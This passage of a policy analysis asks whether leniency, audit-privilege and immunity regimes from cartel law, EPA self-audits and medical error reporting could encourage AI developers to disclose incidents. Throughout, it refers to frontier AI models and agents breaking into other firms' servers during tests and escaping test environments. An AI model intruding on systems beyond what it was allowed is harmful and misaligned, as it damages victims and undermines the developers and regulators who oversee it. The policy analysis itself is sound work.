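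European law already gives leniency applicants some protection in lawsuits by victims. Victims cannot obtain a company's leniency statement through the courts, and the company normally has to compensate only its own direct and indirect customers. A suit can still be long and expensive.

The evidence is mixed on whether the threat of lawsuits from victims discourages cartel members from applying for leniency. Lapenta looked at nine EU countries that had recently made it easier for victims to sue and found that applications fell afterwards in most of them, but in some the decline had begun earlier. Applications fell similarly in the United States, which had not recently changed its rules on private suits. In an experiment by Bodnar and colleagues (2021), groups of three played a repeated pricing game. When victims could sue, fewer participants applied for leniency and cartels became more stable,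 but the drop in applications was not statistically significant.

Another explanation is that regulators came to rely on confessions and put less effort into finding cartels themselves. If companies noticed, they had less reason to confess. Figures from the pandemic hint at this. In 2020, surprise inspections fell by 64% and leniency applications by 46%. But companies also had other concerns that year, and in 2023 applications rose by 58% while inspections fell by 13%.

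Lapenta doubts that applications fell because leniency had succeeded and fewer cartels were left. Lapenta cites American and European studies which suggest that the share of cartels that go undetected is high and has stayed fairly stable for decades.

The threat of lawsuits seems especially relevant to AI companies. California sued OpenAI after it disclosed its models' break-ins, and a promise not to prosecute would not have prevented the lawsuit. In the worked example, if lawsuits cost the executive another 20 whenever an incident became known, the penalty needed to make a protected executive disclose would rise from about 92 to 200.

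### Other corporate crime

For most other crimes, the Justice Department encourages companies to report themselves without promising anything to their executives. In September 2015, Deputy Attorney General Sally Yates wrote a memo on holding individuals accountable. It said a company would get no credit for cooperating unless it gave prosecutors all the relevant facts about the people involved. In a speech at New York University that month, Yates (2015) said the department had to pursue "not just corporate entities, but also the individuals through which these corporations act."

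In 2016, the Department of Justice began a pilot program for foreign bribery cases that offered companies lower fines, and in some cases no charges, if they reported themselves. This grew into a wider policy for the department's Criminal Division, which revised it in May 2025. On March 10, 2026, the department extended the approach to all corporate criminal cases except antitrust. Cleary Gottlieb's *DOJ Releases First Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) describes the new policy as largely consistent with the Criminal Division's latest version.

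Under the 2026 policy, the department will not prosecute a company that voluntarily discloses misconduct, cooperates and fixes the problem, unless certain aggravating circumstances apply. A company that cooperates fully but falls short on another condition, for instance because its report did not count as voluntary, can still get a 50% to 75% cut in its penalty and an agreement not to prosecute, according to A&O Shearman's *US DOJ releases new uniform corporate enforcement policy*. The department calls these "near miss" cases, a term unrelated to near misses in safety.

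The policy covers only companies. The department says openly that one benefit of corporate disclosures is that they allow it to "quickly pursue culpable individuals." An executive deciding whether to report therefore faces quite different terms depending on the crime:

| | Cartel reported before the government knows of it | Cartel reported later | Most other corporate crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Not charged if first and qualifying | Not charged if first and the evidence against it is still weak | Normally not charged if the disclosure is voluntary |
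| Current executives who cooperate | Not charged | At prosecutors' discretion | No protection under the policy |

According to the National Law Review, the Antitrust Division used to routinely extend leniency to executives whose company confessed late, but in 2017 it reserved the right to exclude those it considered "highly culpable," without defining the term. If personal exposure discourages confessions, late applications should have fallen more than early ones since then. Comparing the two would test this better than looking at the overall decline in applications, which happened in many countries at once.

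There are good reasons to exclude executives from leniency. If confessing always protected them, a chief executive could commit a crime, keep the bonus, and report the company when discovery seemed likely. Excluding them probably does little harm when the culprit is a regional sales manager who paid a bribe, but much more when the culprit is the chief executive.

Figures on disclosures could help show whether this matters in practice, but the department's March announcement doesn't include the number of companies that have come forward or avoided charges since 2016. A total alone would not be enough, because it could be high even if companies mostly reported crimes by junior staff while executives continued to hide their own.

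The 2026 policy would apply to a prosecution under the federal hacking law, and could spare an AI developer that reported a break-in by its model. Anthropic, which found its own incidents, would have had a strong case for leniency in July 2026. Prosecutors might not have considered OpenAI's announcement voluntary, because Hugging Face had already gone to the FBI. The policy would not have protected the people who approved the tests at either company.

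It is also unclear whether a developer would have to report directly to the Justice Department. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy* (2026) says that some disclosures to other agencies may qualify. A company that sent a short incident report to California's emergency office could not safely assume that the report would qualify.

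### Differences between a cartel and an AI incident

Cartel leniency depends heavily on distrust among the conspirators. Hammond asked his audience to imagine that five conspirators call an emergency meeting and one doesn't turn up. He may have missed his plane, or he may already be talking to prosecutors, so each of the others has a reason to confess first. When a frontier developer's model breaks into another firm's server, usually only one company is to blame, so no competitor can confess before it does.

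Employees could partly fill that gap. An engineer who set up a faulty test and fears prosecution might report it in exchange for leniency, as might a contractor such as Irregular. Executives who know this have a reason to report first. But leniency doesn't help an engineer who only read the logs and committed no crime. That engineer would need protection from retaliation, and perhaps a reward.

Of the 21 experts GAO consulted in 2011, nine said that rewards for reporting cartels could help to detect or deter them, while 11 said rewards could hinder enforcement. All 16 who took a position on protection from retaliation supported it. The Justice Department paid its first antitrust whistleblower award, of $1 million, in January 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *Strengthening investigative powers signifies a continued appetite for enforcement*. It's too early to know whether such awards will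 lead more companies to confess.

Granting leniency to one member of a cartel helps prosecutors convict the others. From 1997 to 2004, American antitrust fines exceeded $2.5 billion, and leniency applicants assisted the investigations behind more than 90% of that sum. If the government grants leniency to the only company responsible for an AI incident, it learns what happened and the victims get a warning, but it may have nobody left to punish. That is easier to justify after an accident than when a developer knowingly skipped safety work.

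The cartel rules would also need rewriting to fit a single company. To qualify, an applicant must clearly not have been the leader or originator of the crime. This makes sense for a conspiracy, where it prevents the ringleader from recruiting others and then betraying them. But a developer acting alone would almost always be the originator of the crime it was confessing to.

Cartel members usually know that they are breaking the law. Hammond described executives who used code names and prepaid calling cards and hid incriminating papers in attics. An AI executive may not know whether a model's break-in was a crime, and may be reluctant to call it one. The leniency rule in force before November 2008 would suit AI incidents better, because an applicant had only to admit possible involvement in a conspiracy, whereas it must now admit a violation.

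However, companies that are unsure whether they broke the law sometimes report anyway. In fiscal year 2005, soon after Congress reduced civil damages for leniency applicants, companies rushed to report even borderline conduct. Of that year's 25 applications, 17 were withdrawn or rejected because there had been no criminal violation. Those companies seem to have decided that reporting too much was safer than reporting too little. AI executives might do the same if the protection were good enough and reporting did not require a confession. Regulators would then have to read many reports of lawful events, though some of those reports would still be useful for AI safety.

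The requirement to report promptly would be harder to apply to AI companies. A price-fixing company can usually say when its lawyers found the evidence. OpenAI saw the first warning signs nearly two months before it linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack, and a prosecutor could argue that the company discovered the problem at any point in between.

Cartel members have reason to fear investigators. The Antitrust Division can search offices and homes, secretly record meetings with an insider's help, and use one investigation to find leads for the next. It had been investigating the vitamin industry for more than two years, and had uncovered several smaller conspiracies, before the French company Rhône-Poulenc sought amnesty and helped expose a worldwide cartel. AI regulators have no comparable record of finding incidents on their own. Until they have one, an offer of leniency is most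 likely to attract developers whose victims or employees already know enough to expose them.

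## Environmental self-audits, privilege and immunity

Environmental regulators, unlike those who oversee AI, have long experience of finding violations themselves. But a polluting factory resembles a frontier AI developer more closely than a cartel does. Like the developer, the factory usually has no conspirators who might confess first, and it may not know about a violation until it looks for one. Since the 1990s, American states have offered such companies legal protection for auditing themselves. The protections differed by state, so researchers could compare them.

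### The fight over audit reports

An environmental audit is a company's own systematic check of whether it complies with environmental law. An auditor might compare a plant's emissions with its permit, inspect the waste drums, and write a report listing every violation. In the 1990s, companies complained, with some reason, that such a report gave prosecutors a ready-made case. Knight's *Encouraging Regulated Entities to Comply* reports that environmental criminal indictments rose from 40 in 1983 to 186 in 1993. Colorado had also pursued the brewer Coors over emissions that the company's own review had uncovered.

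The Independence Institute, a Colorado think tank that supported legal protection for audits, cited a survey of companies that already audited. Of these, 64% said that dropping penalties for violations they found, reported and corrected would encourage auditing, and 45% mentioned a worry that the results would be used in lawsuits or enforcement actions. Companies would benefit from lighter penalties whether or not they audited more, so their answers are weak evidence of what they would do.

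In *The Fine Print of State Environmental Audit Privileges*, Stensvaag counted 19 states with an audit privilege and at least 24 more where legislators had introduced bills to create one within two years. Many states combined the privilege with immunity.

A typical privilege law keeps an audit report out of administrative and civil proceedings, and in some states out of criminal ones too. It does not cover information that another law requires the company to report, even if it also appears in the audit. If an audit finds that a plant has been discharging too much mercury, the state may be unable to use the auditor's memo, but it can still use the discharge figures that the permit requires the plant to submit. A company usually loses the privilege if it fails to diligently correct the violations the audit finds.

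A typical immunity law waives the penalty for a violation that a company finds in a voluntary audit, reports promptly and fixes. Texas has offered immunity from civil and administrative penalties since 1995, according to Mondaq's *EPA's Compliance First Directive Creates Pathway for Preemption of Citizen Suits*. Critics call the Texas law a get-out-of-jail-free card, though its immunity does not extend to criminal penalties. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Environmental Audits*, which argues for such laws, notes that they exclude serious, life-threatening or deliberate violations.

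State privilege and immunity laws offered little protection from federal prosecution. *Incentives for Self-Policing* (2000), a policy statement from the Environmental Protection Agency, reports that federal courts had unanimously refused to recognize a privilege for environmental audits in government investigations. The agency also reserved the right to bring its own cases over serious threats to health, repeated violations and criminal conduct. A plant manager who relied on a state privilege might still have to explain the audit report to a federal grand jury.

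### The federal alternative

EPA opposed both kinds of state law and offered companies a discount instead. It issued its Audit Policy in December 1995 and revised it in April 2000. The policy has nine conditions:

- The company found the violation through an audit or a compliance management system.
- No law, permit or court order required the test that revealed it.
- The company told EPA in writing within 21 days of discovering that a violation had, or may have, occurred.
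- It did so before a regulator, whistleblower or other outsider had raised the matter or was about to.
- It corrected the violation, normally within 60 days, and repaired any harm.
- It agreed to take steps to prevent a recurrence.
- It had not committed the same or a closely related violation at that site in the past three years, or as part of a pattern across several sites in the past five.
- The violation did no serious actual harm, posed no imminent and substantial danger, and did not breach an order or settlement.
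- The company cooperated with EPA.

A civil penalty has two parts, one to recover what the company gained by breaking the law and one to punish it. A company that meets all nine conditions pays none of the punitive part, and one that meets all but the first pays 25% of it. EPA can still recover the gain, so that law-abiding competitors aren't at a disadvantage.

Suppose that a factory saved $50,000 by installing a filter late, and that EPA would add $200,000 as punishment. The factory would owe $250,000 if an inspector caught it. If it reported the violation, it would owe $50,000 if it had met every condition, including searching systematically for violations, or $100,000 if it had found the violation by chance. Leaving aside the cost of the filter, reporting makes financial sense if the chance of getting caught is above 20% after a systematic search or 40% after a chance discovery. The discount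 therefore rewards companies for searching for violations as well as reporting them, but it is too small to encourage them to report violations that inspectors rarely find.

Under the policy, EPA will also generally not recommend criminal charges against a company that meets the last eight conditions and acts in good faith, though the Justice Department makes the final decision. EPA may still recommend charges against any manager or employee who committed a crime. In a criminal case, the company must give investigators access to all its employees, the auditors and the relevant part of the audit report. An executive who approves a disclosure may therefore be giving investigators access to witnesses against him.

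The company loses its own protection if senior officials were consciously involved in a violation or willfully blind to it. This prevents a company from committing a crime as a matter of policy and then confessing to get a lighter penalty. But if the chief executive is the culprit, neither the executive nor the company can count on benefiting from disclosure.

EPA objected to privilege mainly because it hides evidence from people who need it. An audit report may show why a violation happened, how much damage it did and how to prevent another. A privilege could keep that information from neighbors who had drunk contaminated water. EPA objected to immunity because it prevents regulators from setting a penalty that fits the violation and from punishing individuals who endanger others. The agency had some influence over state legislators, because states that run federal environmental programs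 must keep enough enforcement power to do so. In 1997, Texas and Michigan amended their laws to meet federal requirements.

EPA had also said since 1986 that it would not routinely ask for audit reports. Stoner and Miller (1999), who both worked at EPA, call companies' fear that it would "more perception than reality" in *National Conference of State Legislatures Study Finds That State Environmental Audit Laws*. EPA had used audits in few enforcement cases. But companies decide whether to audit based on the risk they perceive, and a state agency, not EPA, pursued Coors.

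OpenAI would have had trouble meeting a similar deadline after its models broke into Hugging Face. EPA's 21-day period begins when any employee has a reasonable basis for believing a violation may have occurred. An OpenAI team had seen some of the agents' unauthorized activity nearly two months before the company's announcement.

The condition on voluntary discovery would cause a different problem for AI companies, because the more safety testing a legislature requires, the fewer discoveries would qualify for the discount. A developer that found a dangerous failure in a mandatory assessment would get no discount for reporting it. Legislators could address this by dropping the condition or by making the report mandatory too.

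### The Audit Policy in 2026

The Audit Policy was still in force in mid-2026, with the same penalty reductions and the same nine conditions, according to EPA's website. Companies now disclose most civil violations through an automated online system that the agency announced in 2015, but they must report potential crimes separately.

EPA's approach to enforcement has changed more than the policy. In a memo on December 5, 2025, the agency's acting enforcement chief, Craig Pritzlaff, told staff to put compliance ahead of prolonged negotiation or aggressive enforcement (Fish and Walkley, 2026, *Client Notice EPA Memorandum*). Mondaq's *Navigating EPA's New Enforcement Playbook* notes that the memo did not create an audit privilege or change penalty policies, and suggests that companies may find it easier to block lawsuits by private citizens. Aldhous's *The Trump EPA Is a Toothless Friend of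 Polluting Industries, Analysis Shows* (September 2026) describes a broader retreat from policing air and water pollution.

In 2025, the Justice Department's environmental prosecutors had a self-reporting policy for criminal cases that was less generous than the Criminal Division's, according to Crowell & Moring's *Aligning with EPA's Compliance First Enforcement Policy*. The department-wide policy of March 2026 now covers environmental crimes, and it too protects only companies.

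These changes weakened the threat of inspection but left the discount for disclosing the same, so they help test why companies disclose. If companies disclose mainly because they fear inspectors, disclosures should fall.

### Whether legal protection led to more audits

The best-known study of the state laws is a 1998 survey by the National Conference of State Legislatures, which serves state lawmakers. Interviewers questioned environmental managers at 988 manufacturing facilities, 41% of those they approached. EPA paid for the survey but did not design the questions or write the report. Stoner and Miller give the results for three groups of states:

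| | Privilege and immunity law | Audit policy only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilities that audited | 78% | 82% | 80% |
| Facilities that had audited four years earlier | 74% | 76% | 73% |
| Auditing facilities that had ever disclosed a violation found in an audit | 28% | 29% | 29% |
| Non-auditing facilities that gave fear of how regulators would use the audit as a very important reason | 47% | 36% | 57% |

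Auditing increased everywhere, but slightly less in states with a privilege and immunity law. None of the differences in auditing rates was statistically significant. Among managers who knew their state had such a law, 62% said it had made no difference to their audit program and 27% said it had made a minor difference.

Stoner and Miller conclude that the advertised benefits of the laws "simply do not exist", but the survey does not support so strong a claim. If the facilities divided evenly among the three groups, an increase of about four percentage points in auditing could have gone undetected. The survey also covered only manufacturers that held major environmental permits and reported their toxic releases. Most of them were auditing before their states passed any law, so they had less room to increase auditing than smaller companies with no audit program.

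The last row of the table suggests that some managers did fear self-incrimination. About half of those whose facilities did not audit considered it a very important reason. This fear was less common in states with a law than in states with neither a law nor a policy, but only about 200 of the surveyed facilities did not audit, so the gap could be due to chance. Overall, the most important reason for not auditing was having few compliance problems.

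About 90% of facilities that audited said a very important reason was to find and correct violations before an inspector did, while a third said the same about getting more lenient inspections or enforcement. Enforcement seems to have encouraged audits more than it discouraged them, at least among large manufacturers facing mainly civil penalties.

*Do Environmental Audits Improve Long-term Compliance* (Evans, Liu and Stafford, 2011) examined which manufacturers in Michigan conducted environmental audits. Larger facilities and those under stricter regulation were more likely to audit, while those with poor compliance records were less likely. Michigan had passed a privilege and immunity law in 1996, so legal protection evidently did not persuade all of the worst offenders to audit. Pfaff and Sanchirico's theory predicts something similar, because a company that expects to find many expensive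 problems has more reason to avoid looking.

### Whether it led to more disclosure

In the 1998 survey, facilities in all three groups of states were about equally likely to have disclosed a violation. But the interviewers asked whether a facility had ever disclosed one, so the figures include disclosures made before the state laws existed. A real increase in more recent disclosures could easily have gone undetected.

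Later studies looked at disclosures directly and were more favorable to legal protection. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel (2008) studied which facilities used EPA's Audit Policy. They found that a facility was more likely to disclose a violation if regulators had recently inspected it or taken other enforcement action, and also if state law gave it immunity for what it disclosed. *Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing* (Guerrero and Innes, 2008) reports that Stafford's 2006 work likewise found that self-policing policies generally made disclosure more likely.

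Stafford (2007), in *Should you turn yourself in*, used federal records on hazardous-waste facilities and found that facilities facing frequent inspections disclosed more than those with little chance of one. This fits the worked example, in which an executive becomes more willing to disclose as the chance of discovery rises. But inspectors tend to visit large or troubled facilities, which also have more violations to disclose, and a statistical model can only partly correct for this difference.

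In a 2006 article, however, Paul Stretesky found no evidence that inspections or enforcement actions made companies more likely to use the policy. He did find that large companies used it more than small ones.

Stoner and Miller describe two local campaigns that show how threatening inspections and reducing penalties can work together. In one, EPA's Midwestern office wrote to 22 small steel mills in 1996, offering reduced penalties for violations they reported and warning that inspections would follow in 1997. Twelve mills disclosed violations and paid no penalty. There was no comparison group, but it seems unlikely that more than half of the mills would have come forward in that period without the letter.

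In Missouri, EPA gave rock-crushing companies three months to admit that they had skipped required emissions tests. Forty-five companies reported violations at 70 plants and paid an average of about $20,000. EPA then went after companies that had stayed silent, and the last to settle paid about $400,000. If that penalty was typical, reporting was worthwhile for any company that thought its chance of getting caught was above 5%. But the last company to settle may have paid more because it was the largest offender.

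A frontier AI regulator could try something similar by announcing that it will inspect developers' test records in six months and offering lenient terms to those who report intrusions before then. The Missouri campaign worked partly because EPA and the state could identify the companies the rules covered and check whether they had done the tests. An AI regulator would need access to logs, and enough staff to read them, for developers to take its deadline seriously.

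### What companies chose to disclose

By October 1999, about 670 organizations had used the Audit Policy to disclose actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities. By the end of 2020, those totals had grown to more than 10,000 organizations and nearly 28,000 facilities, according to EPA (2021). In a survey EPA conducted during the policy's first few years, 88% of companies that had used the policy said they would use it again.

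The totals are less impressive than they look, because more than half of the violations companies disclosed were of reporting rules under a single law, which requires companies to tell officials and the public about hazardous chemicals. Firefighters need this information when they enter a burning building. But failing to send in a form is very different from polluting a river, and few executives would expect to go to prison for it.

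Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues compared the violations companies disclosed with those the government found. They found that the disclosed violations were typically minor, and questioned whether EPA's self-audit policy had achieved as much as the agency claimed.

Missing paperwork is common, easy to find in an audit and cheap to correct, so it would probably dominate the disclosures even if companies concealed nothing. The policy also excludes violations that cause serious harm, although EPA said in 2000 that it had never used that exclusion to turn anyone down. But the same pattern would appear if companies used the policy to clear up small problems and kept quiet about large ones. A regulator that judged an AI reporting program by the number of reports could repeat EPA's mistake of citing rising disclosures as a sign of success.

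### Whether pollution fell

More audits and disclosures are useful only if they lead to less pollution, or at least faster cleanup. Economists have studied whether they do by comparing companies that audit with those that don't, companies that disclose with those that don't, and states with different laws.

In *Fostering Regulatory Compliance*, Khanna and Widyawati (2011) studied facilities belonging to large American companies in the S&P 500. They estimated the decision to audit and compliance with clean-air rules together, because companies that already obey the law may be more willing to audit, which would make audits look more effective than they are. They found that facilities were more likely to comply if their parent company audited. In Michigan, by contrast, Evans and colleagues found that auditing had no significant long-term effect on compliance or the chance of an inspection.

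Both results can be right, because one concerns air pollution at roughly the time of the audit and the other concerns hazardous waste in later years. An audit may lead a company to fix the problems it finds but do little to prevent later ones.

Disclosure seems to be a better sign of future behavior. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that companies that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves went on to improve both their compliance and their environmental performance. Regulators also shifted their attention to other companies, which could make compliance look better than it was, because less frequent inspections find fewer violations. The environmental results are more reassuring, since an earlier version of the study found that facilities that committed to self-policing had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution.

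In that version, however, Toffel and Short found evidence of improvement only among facilities that already had clean records, not among those with a history of problems. Stafford found that, after disclosing, the chance of inspection fell more for hazardous-waste facilities with poor records than for those with good records. If both findings hold, regulators were reducing scrutiny most for some of the facilities least likely to improve. An AI regulator should therefore be careful about treating a frank report as proof that a developer has fixed its testing.

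Stafford (2005), in *Does Self-Policing Help the Environment*, compared compliance with hazardous-waste rules before and after EPA introduced its Audit Policy and found no significant evidence of a change. Guerrero and Innes point out that her measure counts every violation equally, from a missing record to a dangerous leak. A policy could therefore reduce the number of facilities with violations while pollution got worse, or the reverse.

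### Privilege and immunity compared

Guerrero and Innes studied pollution itself, using data on toxic emissions and the number of government inspections for each industry in each state from 1989 to 2003, which includes years before and after most of the laws. They controlled for lasting differences among the industries and for nationwide changes. Pollution and inspections tended to fall in states that adopted a privilege or limited immunity and to rise in states with sweeping immunity. The published version, *Self-Policing Statutes* (Guerrero and Innes 2013), again finds that privilege tends to reduce pollution and sweeping immunity tends to increase it.

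They argue that privilege and immunity both encourage companies to audit, but sweeping immunity does more to weaken the incentive to prevent accidents. Suppose a company that hides a spill has a 20% chance of a $100,000 fine, or an expected fine of $20,000. If the law reduces the fine to $15,000 for companies that report, they keep most of their incentive to prevent spills. If it cancels the fine, a company that plans to report pays only for the cleanup. A privilege keeps the fine but prevents regulators from using the audit to prove that the company was careless.

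This is the best available evidence that the form of protection matters, but Guerrero and Innes did not observe audits. They inferred that the laws encouraged auditing, whereas the 1998 survey found no more auditing in states with such laws. Both findings could be right if the laws made audits more thorough rather than more common, or mainly affected companies that the survey left out.

The effects of immunity are also hard to separate from those of privilege, because all but two of the states with immunity laws had a privilege too. The comparison depends heavily on differences between states that had both and states that had only a privilege, and those states may have differed in other ways. For example, a legislature that granted polluters immunity may also have been cutting its environmental agency's budget.

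Companies themselves report most American data on toxic emissions. If immunity encouraged them to correct years of incomplete reports, recorded pollution would rise even if actual pollution did not. This is a realistic possibility, because more than half of the violations disclosed under the federal policy concerned reporting on hazardous chemicals.

For AI, the results favor reducing penalties for companies that report incidents over waiving them entirely. A developer that could escape every penalty by reporting its model's break-ins would have less reason to build a secure test environment. A privilege looks better in the pollution data, but it may do more harm for AI incidents, because it would let a company withhold its internal analysis of how a model got out, which is what other developers could learn most from.

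### The missing evidence on managers

None of these studies isolates the effect of a manager's fear of prison. The 1998 survey covered enforcement actions and civil or criminal suits in a single question. The statistical studies compare laws that mostly changed what a company would pay. Stretesky and colleagues used records of federal criminal cases, but according to The Society Pages, they studied whether prosecution or self-monitoring does more to reduce pollution, not whether prosecution affects what companies disclose.

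Thousands of companies have reported violations under the Audit Policy, even though it leaves individuals exposed to prosecution. This counts against the strongest version of the chilling-effect hypothesis, that any personal exposure leads to silence. But most of the reported violations were unlikely to send anyone to prison, so the exposure was slight. Researchers could test the hypothesis better by looking only at serious violations and separating those that implicated senior managers from those that didn't.

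State privilege laws could provide another test, because only some of them apply in criminal proceedings. If fear of personal prosecution discourages audits, auditing should have increased more in states where the privilege covers criminal cases, especially at small firms where the owner is also the responsible manager. Any effect would be smaller because federal courts have refused to recognize the privilege, so even managers with the broadest state protection would still have had to consider the risk of federal prosecution.

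## Medical errors and the prosecution of clinicians

The environmental studies mostly measured how companies respond to fines. In medicine, prosecutors occasionally charge the nurse or doctor who made a mistake, so hospitals offer some evidence of what people do when reporting a mistake could send them to prison. Most of that evidence concerns front-line staff, not executives.

### Why medicine began protecting reports

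In 1999, the Institute of Medicine, a nonprofit that advises the American government, estimated that medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 people a year in the country's hospitals. Its report, *To Err Is Human* (2000), blamed badly designed systems more than careless individuals. Hospitals could fix those systems only if staff told them what had gone wrong.

The Institute of Medicine wanted two kinds of reporting. Hospitals would have to report the most serious harm to state governments, while a voluntary system would collect other errors and keep those reports out of lawsuits. Anonymity would give some protection to people who reported errors, but a lawyer who knew the date and the ward might still identify them. The institute therefore recommended legal protection as well, which would also let analysts keep their names and call them to ask what happened.

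Congress passed the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act in 2005. Under the federal health department's rules (HHS, 2008), hospitals and clinicians can send reports to a "patient safety organization", an outside body that pools them and looks for patterns. The Act calls the protected material "patient safety work product", and the U.S. Code's *Privilege and confidentiality protections* shields it from subpoenas in civil, criminal and disciplinary proceedings. The Act doesn't cover the patient's medical record or other documents that exist separately. If a nurse gives the wrong drug, a court can see the chart and the drug cabinet's log, but normally not the safety committee's analysis.

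The Act gives clinicians less protection in criminal cases than in lawsuits. A judge can release work product for a criminal trial after reading it in private and finding that it contains evidence of a crime, matters to the case and is not reasonably available elsewhere. The U.S. Code (2010) also lets people who hold the material give it to the police if they reasonably believe that it relates to a crime and that law enforcement needs it.

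Even in civil cases, the privilege is less dependable than it looks. *An Uncertain Privilege Is No Privilege At All*, by three Pennsylvania lawyers (Faben, Melamed and Nankerville, 2024), argues that courts and litigants misunderstand it. Hospital lawyers would naturally want a broad privilege, but the point in the title is sound, because a nurse decides whether to write something down long before any judge rules on whether it is privileged.

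Denmark's Act on Patient Safety, in force since January 2004, obliges front-line staff to report adverse events, hospital owners to act on the reports, and the national health board to share the lessons. A clause quoted by the Health Foundation, a British charity, protects people who report from employers' discipline, regulators' sanctions and criminal penalties "as a result of such reporting". The clause doesn't excuse the error itself. If a patient complains, the authorities can still investigate using other evidence, so the protection resembles use immunity.

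Danish hospitals reported 5,740 events in the first twelve months, according to *The Danish patient safety experience* (Lundgaard, Raboel and colleagues, 2005). By 2016 the annual figure was 42,797, though *Patient safety incidents in Danish hospitals seriously under-reported* (CPH Post, 2017) said the real number of incidents was probably much higher. Protection from punishment evidently made a lot of reporting possible, but Danish researchers have estimated that only about 4% of incidents reach the national database. *Patient safety in a health technology assessment perspective* (Jensen, Christensen and colleagues, 2010) found no evidence that the Act had made patients safer, despite the money spent on the reporting system.

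### Just culture

Hospitals needed a rule for deciding which mistakes to forgive, because few people would excuse a surgeon who operated drunk. "Just culture" is the usual answer. In the version that the American safety consultant David Marx popularized, managers sort conduct into three types:

- **Human error** is a slip, such as misreading a label. Managers console the person and fix the label.
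- **At-risk behavior** is a shortcut whose danger the person has stopped noticing, such as skipping a check that everyone on the ward skips. Managers coach the person and ask why the shortcut is common.
- **Reckless behavior** is the conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Managers may punish it.

Paradiso (2022) explains in *Rebuilding trust in just culture* that just culture depends on staff trusting managers not to hold honest reports against them. But the person who reports an error doesn't decide how it is classified. A nurse may consider an error a slip while a manager, a licensing board or a prosecutor considers it reckless, and it is harder to judge the error fairly when someone has died. A hospital can promise to be lenient itself, but it can't control whether the district attorney prosecutes.

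### RaDonda Vaught

On December 26, 2017, doctors at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville sent 75-year-old Charlene Murphey for a scan. She was claustrophobic, so they prescribed the sedative Versed. Her nurse, RaDonda Vaught, typed "VE" into an electronic drug cabinet that listed Versed under its generic name, midazolam. When nothing came up, Vaught used an override that gave her access to more drugs, typed "VE" again, and took out vecuronium, which paralyzes the muscles a patient needs to breathe. Murphey died the next day, according to KFF Health News' *In Nurse’s Trial, Investigator Says Hospital Bears ‘Heavy’ Responsibility for Patient Death*.

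Many nurses know Vaught for reporting her own mistake and going on trial for it. Another nurse had first found the leftover drug, shown it to Vaught and told her that it wasn't Versed, according to Patient Safety Solutions. Vaught then told a physician and a nurse practitioner, according to her account in a federal interview reprinted by ZDoggMD, a medical website. By then she could not easily have hidden the error, although she could have said much less about it.

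Vanderbilt used what it learned from the error only internally. Starting on January 19, 2018, a working group reviewed which paralyzing drugs nurses could obtain by override and decided to take vecuronium off the list, according to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services' *Statement of Deficiencies and Plan of Correction* (2018). The hospital did not report the error to state or federal regulators, although the law required it to, and told the medical examiner that Murphey had died of natural causes. It fired Vaught and reached a settlement with Murphey's family that barred them from discussing the death in public.

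Months later, an anonymous tip alerted federal and state health officials. Federal inspectors arrived unannounced on October 31, 2018, and the state health department notified the Tennessee Bureau of Investigation. The tip, rather than Vaught's report to her colleagues, therefore led prosecutors to her. Without it, her report would probably have stayed inside the hospital.

RaDonda Vaught's statements to investigators hurt her at trial. She gave the Tennessee Bureau of Investigation a candid interview, and the court heard the recording on the first day (NewsChannel 5, *'I probably just killed a patient'*). In closing, a prosecutor quoted her as saying that she should have paid more attention and called the pharmacy (Loller, 2022, *Homicide trial for ex-nurse's medication error goes to jury*). The patient-safety privilege could not have helped her, because a statement to a police agent is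 not patient safety work product. A defense lawyer would probably have advised her not to give the interview.

The prosecution called the override reckless. Vaught had also failed to read the drug's name, missed a red warning on its cap, and left Murphey without checking for a bad reaction. Vaught replied that nurses at Vanderbilt used overrides every day, and that the hospital had told them to do so when a software upgrade slowed the cabinets. A former colleague, testifying for the prosecution, confirmed the delays. A hospital investigator writing in the American Academy of Forensic Sciences' *The Nurse Rodonda Vought Case* compared her to a driver who speeds past stop signs and kills a pedestrian.

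Prosecutors had charged Vaught with reckless homicide, but in March 2022 the jury convicted her of the lesser crime of criminally negligent homicide, and of gross neglect of an impaired adult. On the homicide charge, the jury did not find recklessness, the threshold at which just culture would allow punishment. Judge Jennifer Smith sentenced her to three years of probation, after which the court would erase the conviction, according to KFF Health News' *No Prison Time for Tennessee Nurse Convicted of Fatal Drug Error*. Vaught had also lost her nursing license. The state had at first closed its licensing case without action, but reopened it after the criminal investigation.

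Vanderbilt was not punished for the error, although the health department thought it bore a "heavy burden of responsibility". The bureau's agent testified that the death certificate seemed wrong to her but that she had not investigated it as a possible crime.

In 2024, Kentucky became the first state to respond with a law protecting clinicians. House Bill 159 gives them immunity from criminal liability for harm caused by an act or omission in health care, with exceptions that include willful, malicious and intentional misconduct (Dekeseredy, Haggerty and colleagues, 2024, *This is an absolute witch-hunt for nursing, and nobody feels safe*). A prosecutor with evidence like that against Vaught would argue that one of the exceptions applied, so nurses still face some uncertainty. The immunity makes reporting an error less risky but, unlike the Danish clause, does not depend on a report having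 been made, so it covers a nurse who hides an error as fully as one who reports it.

### Hadiza Bawa-Garba

Jack Adcock, a six-year-old boy with Down's syndrome and a heart condition, entered Leicester Royal Infirmary on February 18, 2011, and died that evening of sepsis. Hadiza Bawa-Garba, the trainee doctor in charge of his care, did not recognize how ill he was and was slow to act on his test results. She had recently returned from maternity leave and was covering for an absent colleague. A computer failure had delayed blood results across the hospital, and her supervising consultant was away for part of the day.

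In 2015, a jury convicted Bawa-Garba and a nurse, Isabel Amaro, of gross negligence manslaughter. For this offence, English law requires negligence bad enough for a jury to consider it criminal, but not proof that the defendant saw the danger. Bawa-Garba received a suspended two-year sentence. A medical tribunal suspended her for a year, but the General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates British doctors, thought this too lenient and appealed. The High Court struck her off the register in January 2018. In August the Court of Appeal overturned that decision and restored the suspension.

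Trainee doctors in Britain have to write reflections on their work, including their mistakes, in an electronic portfolio. Many came to believe that prosecutors had used Bawa-Garba's reflections to convict her, although the Medical Protection Society, which had supported her defense, said that her portfolio was not part of the evidence before the jury. Doctors still had some reason to fear that their own reflections could be used against them, because no rule prevented prosecutors from asking for them.

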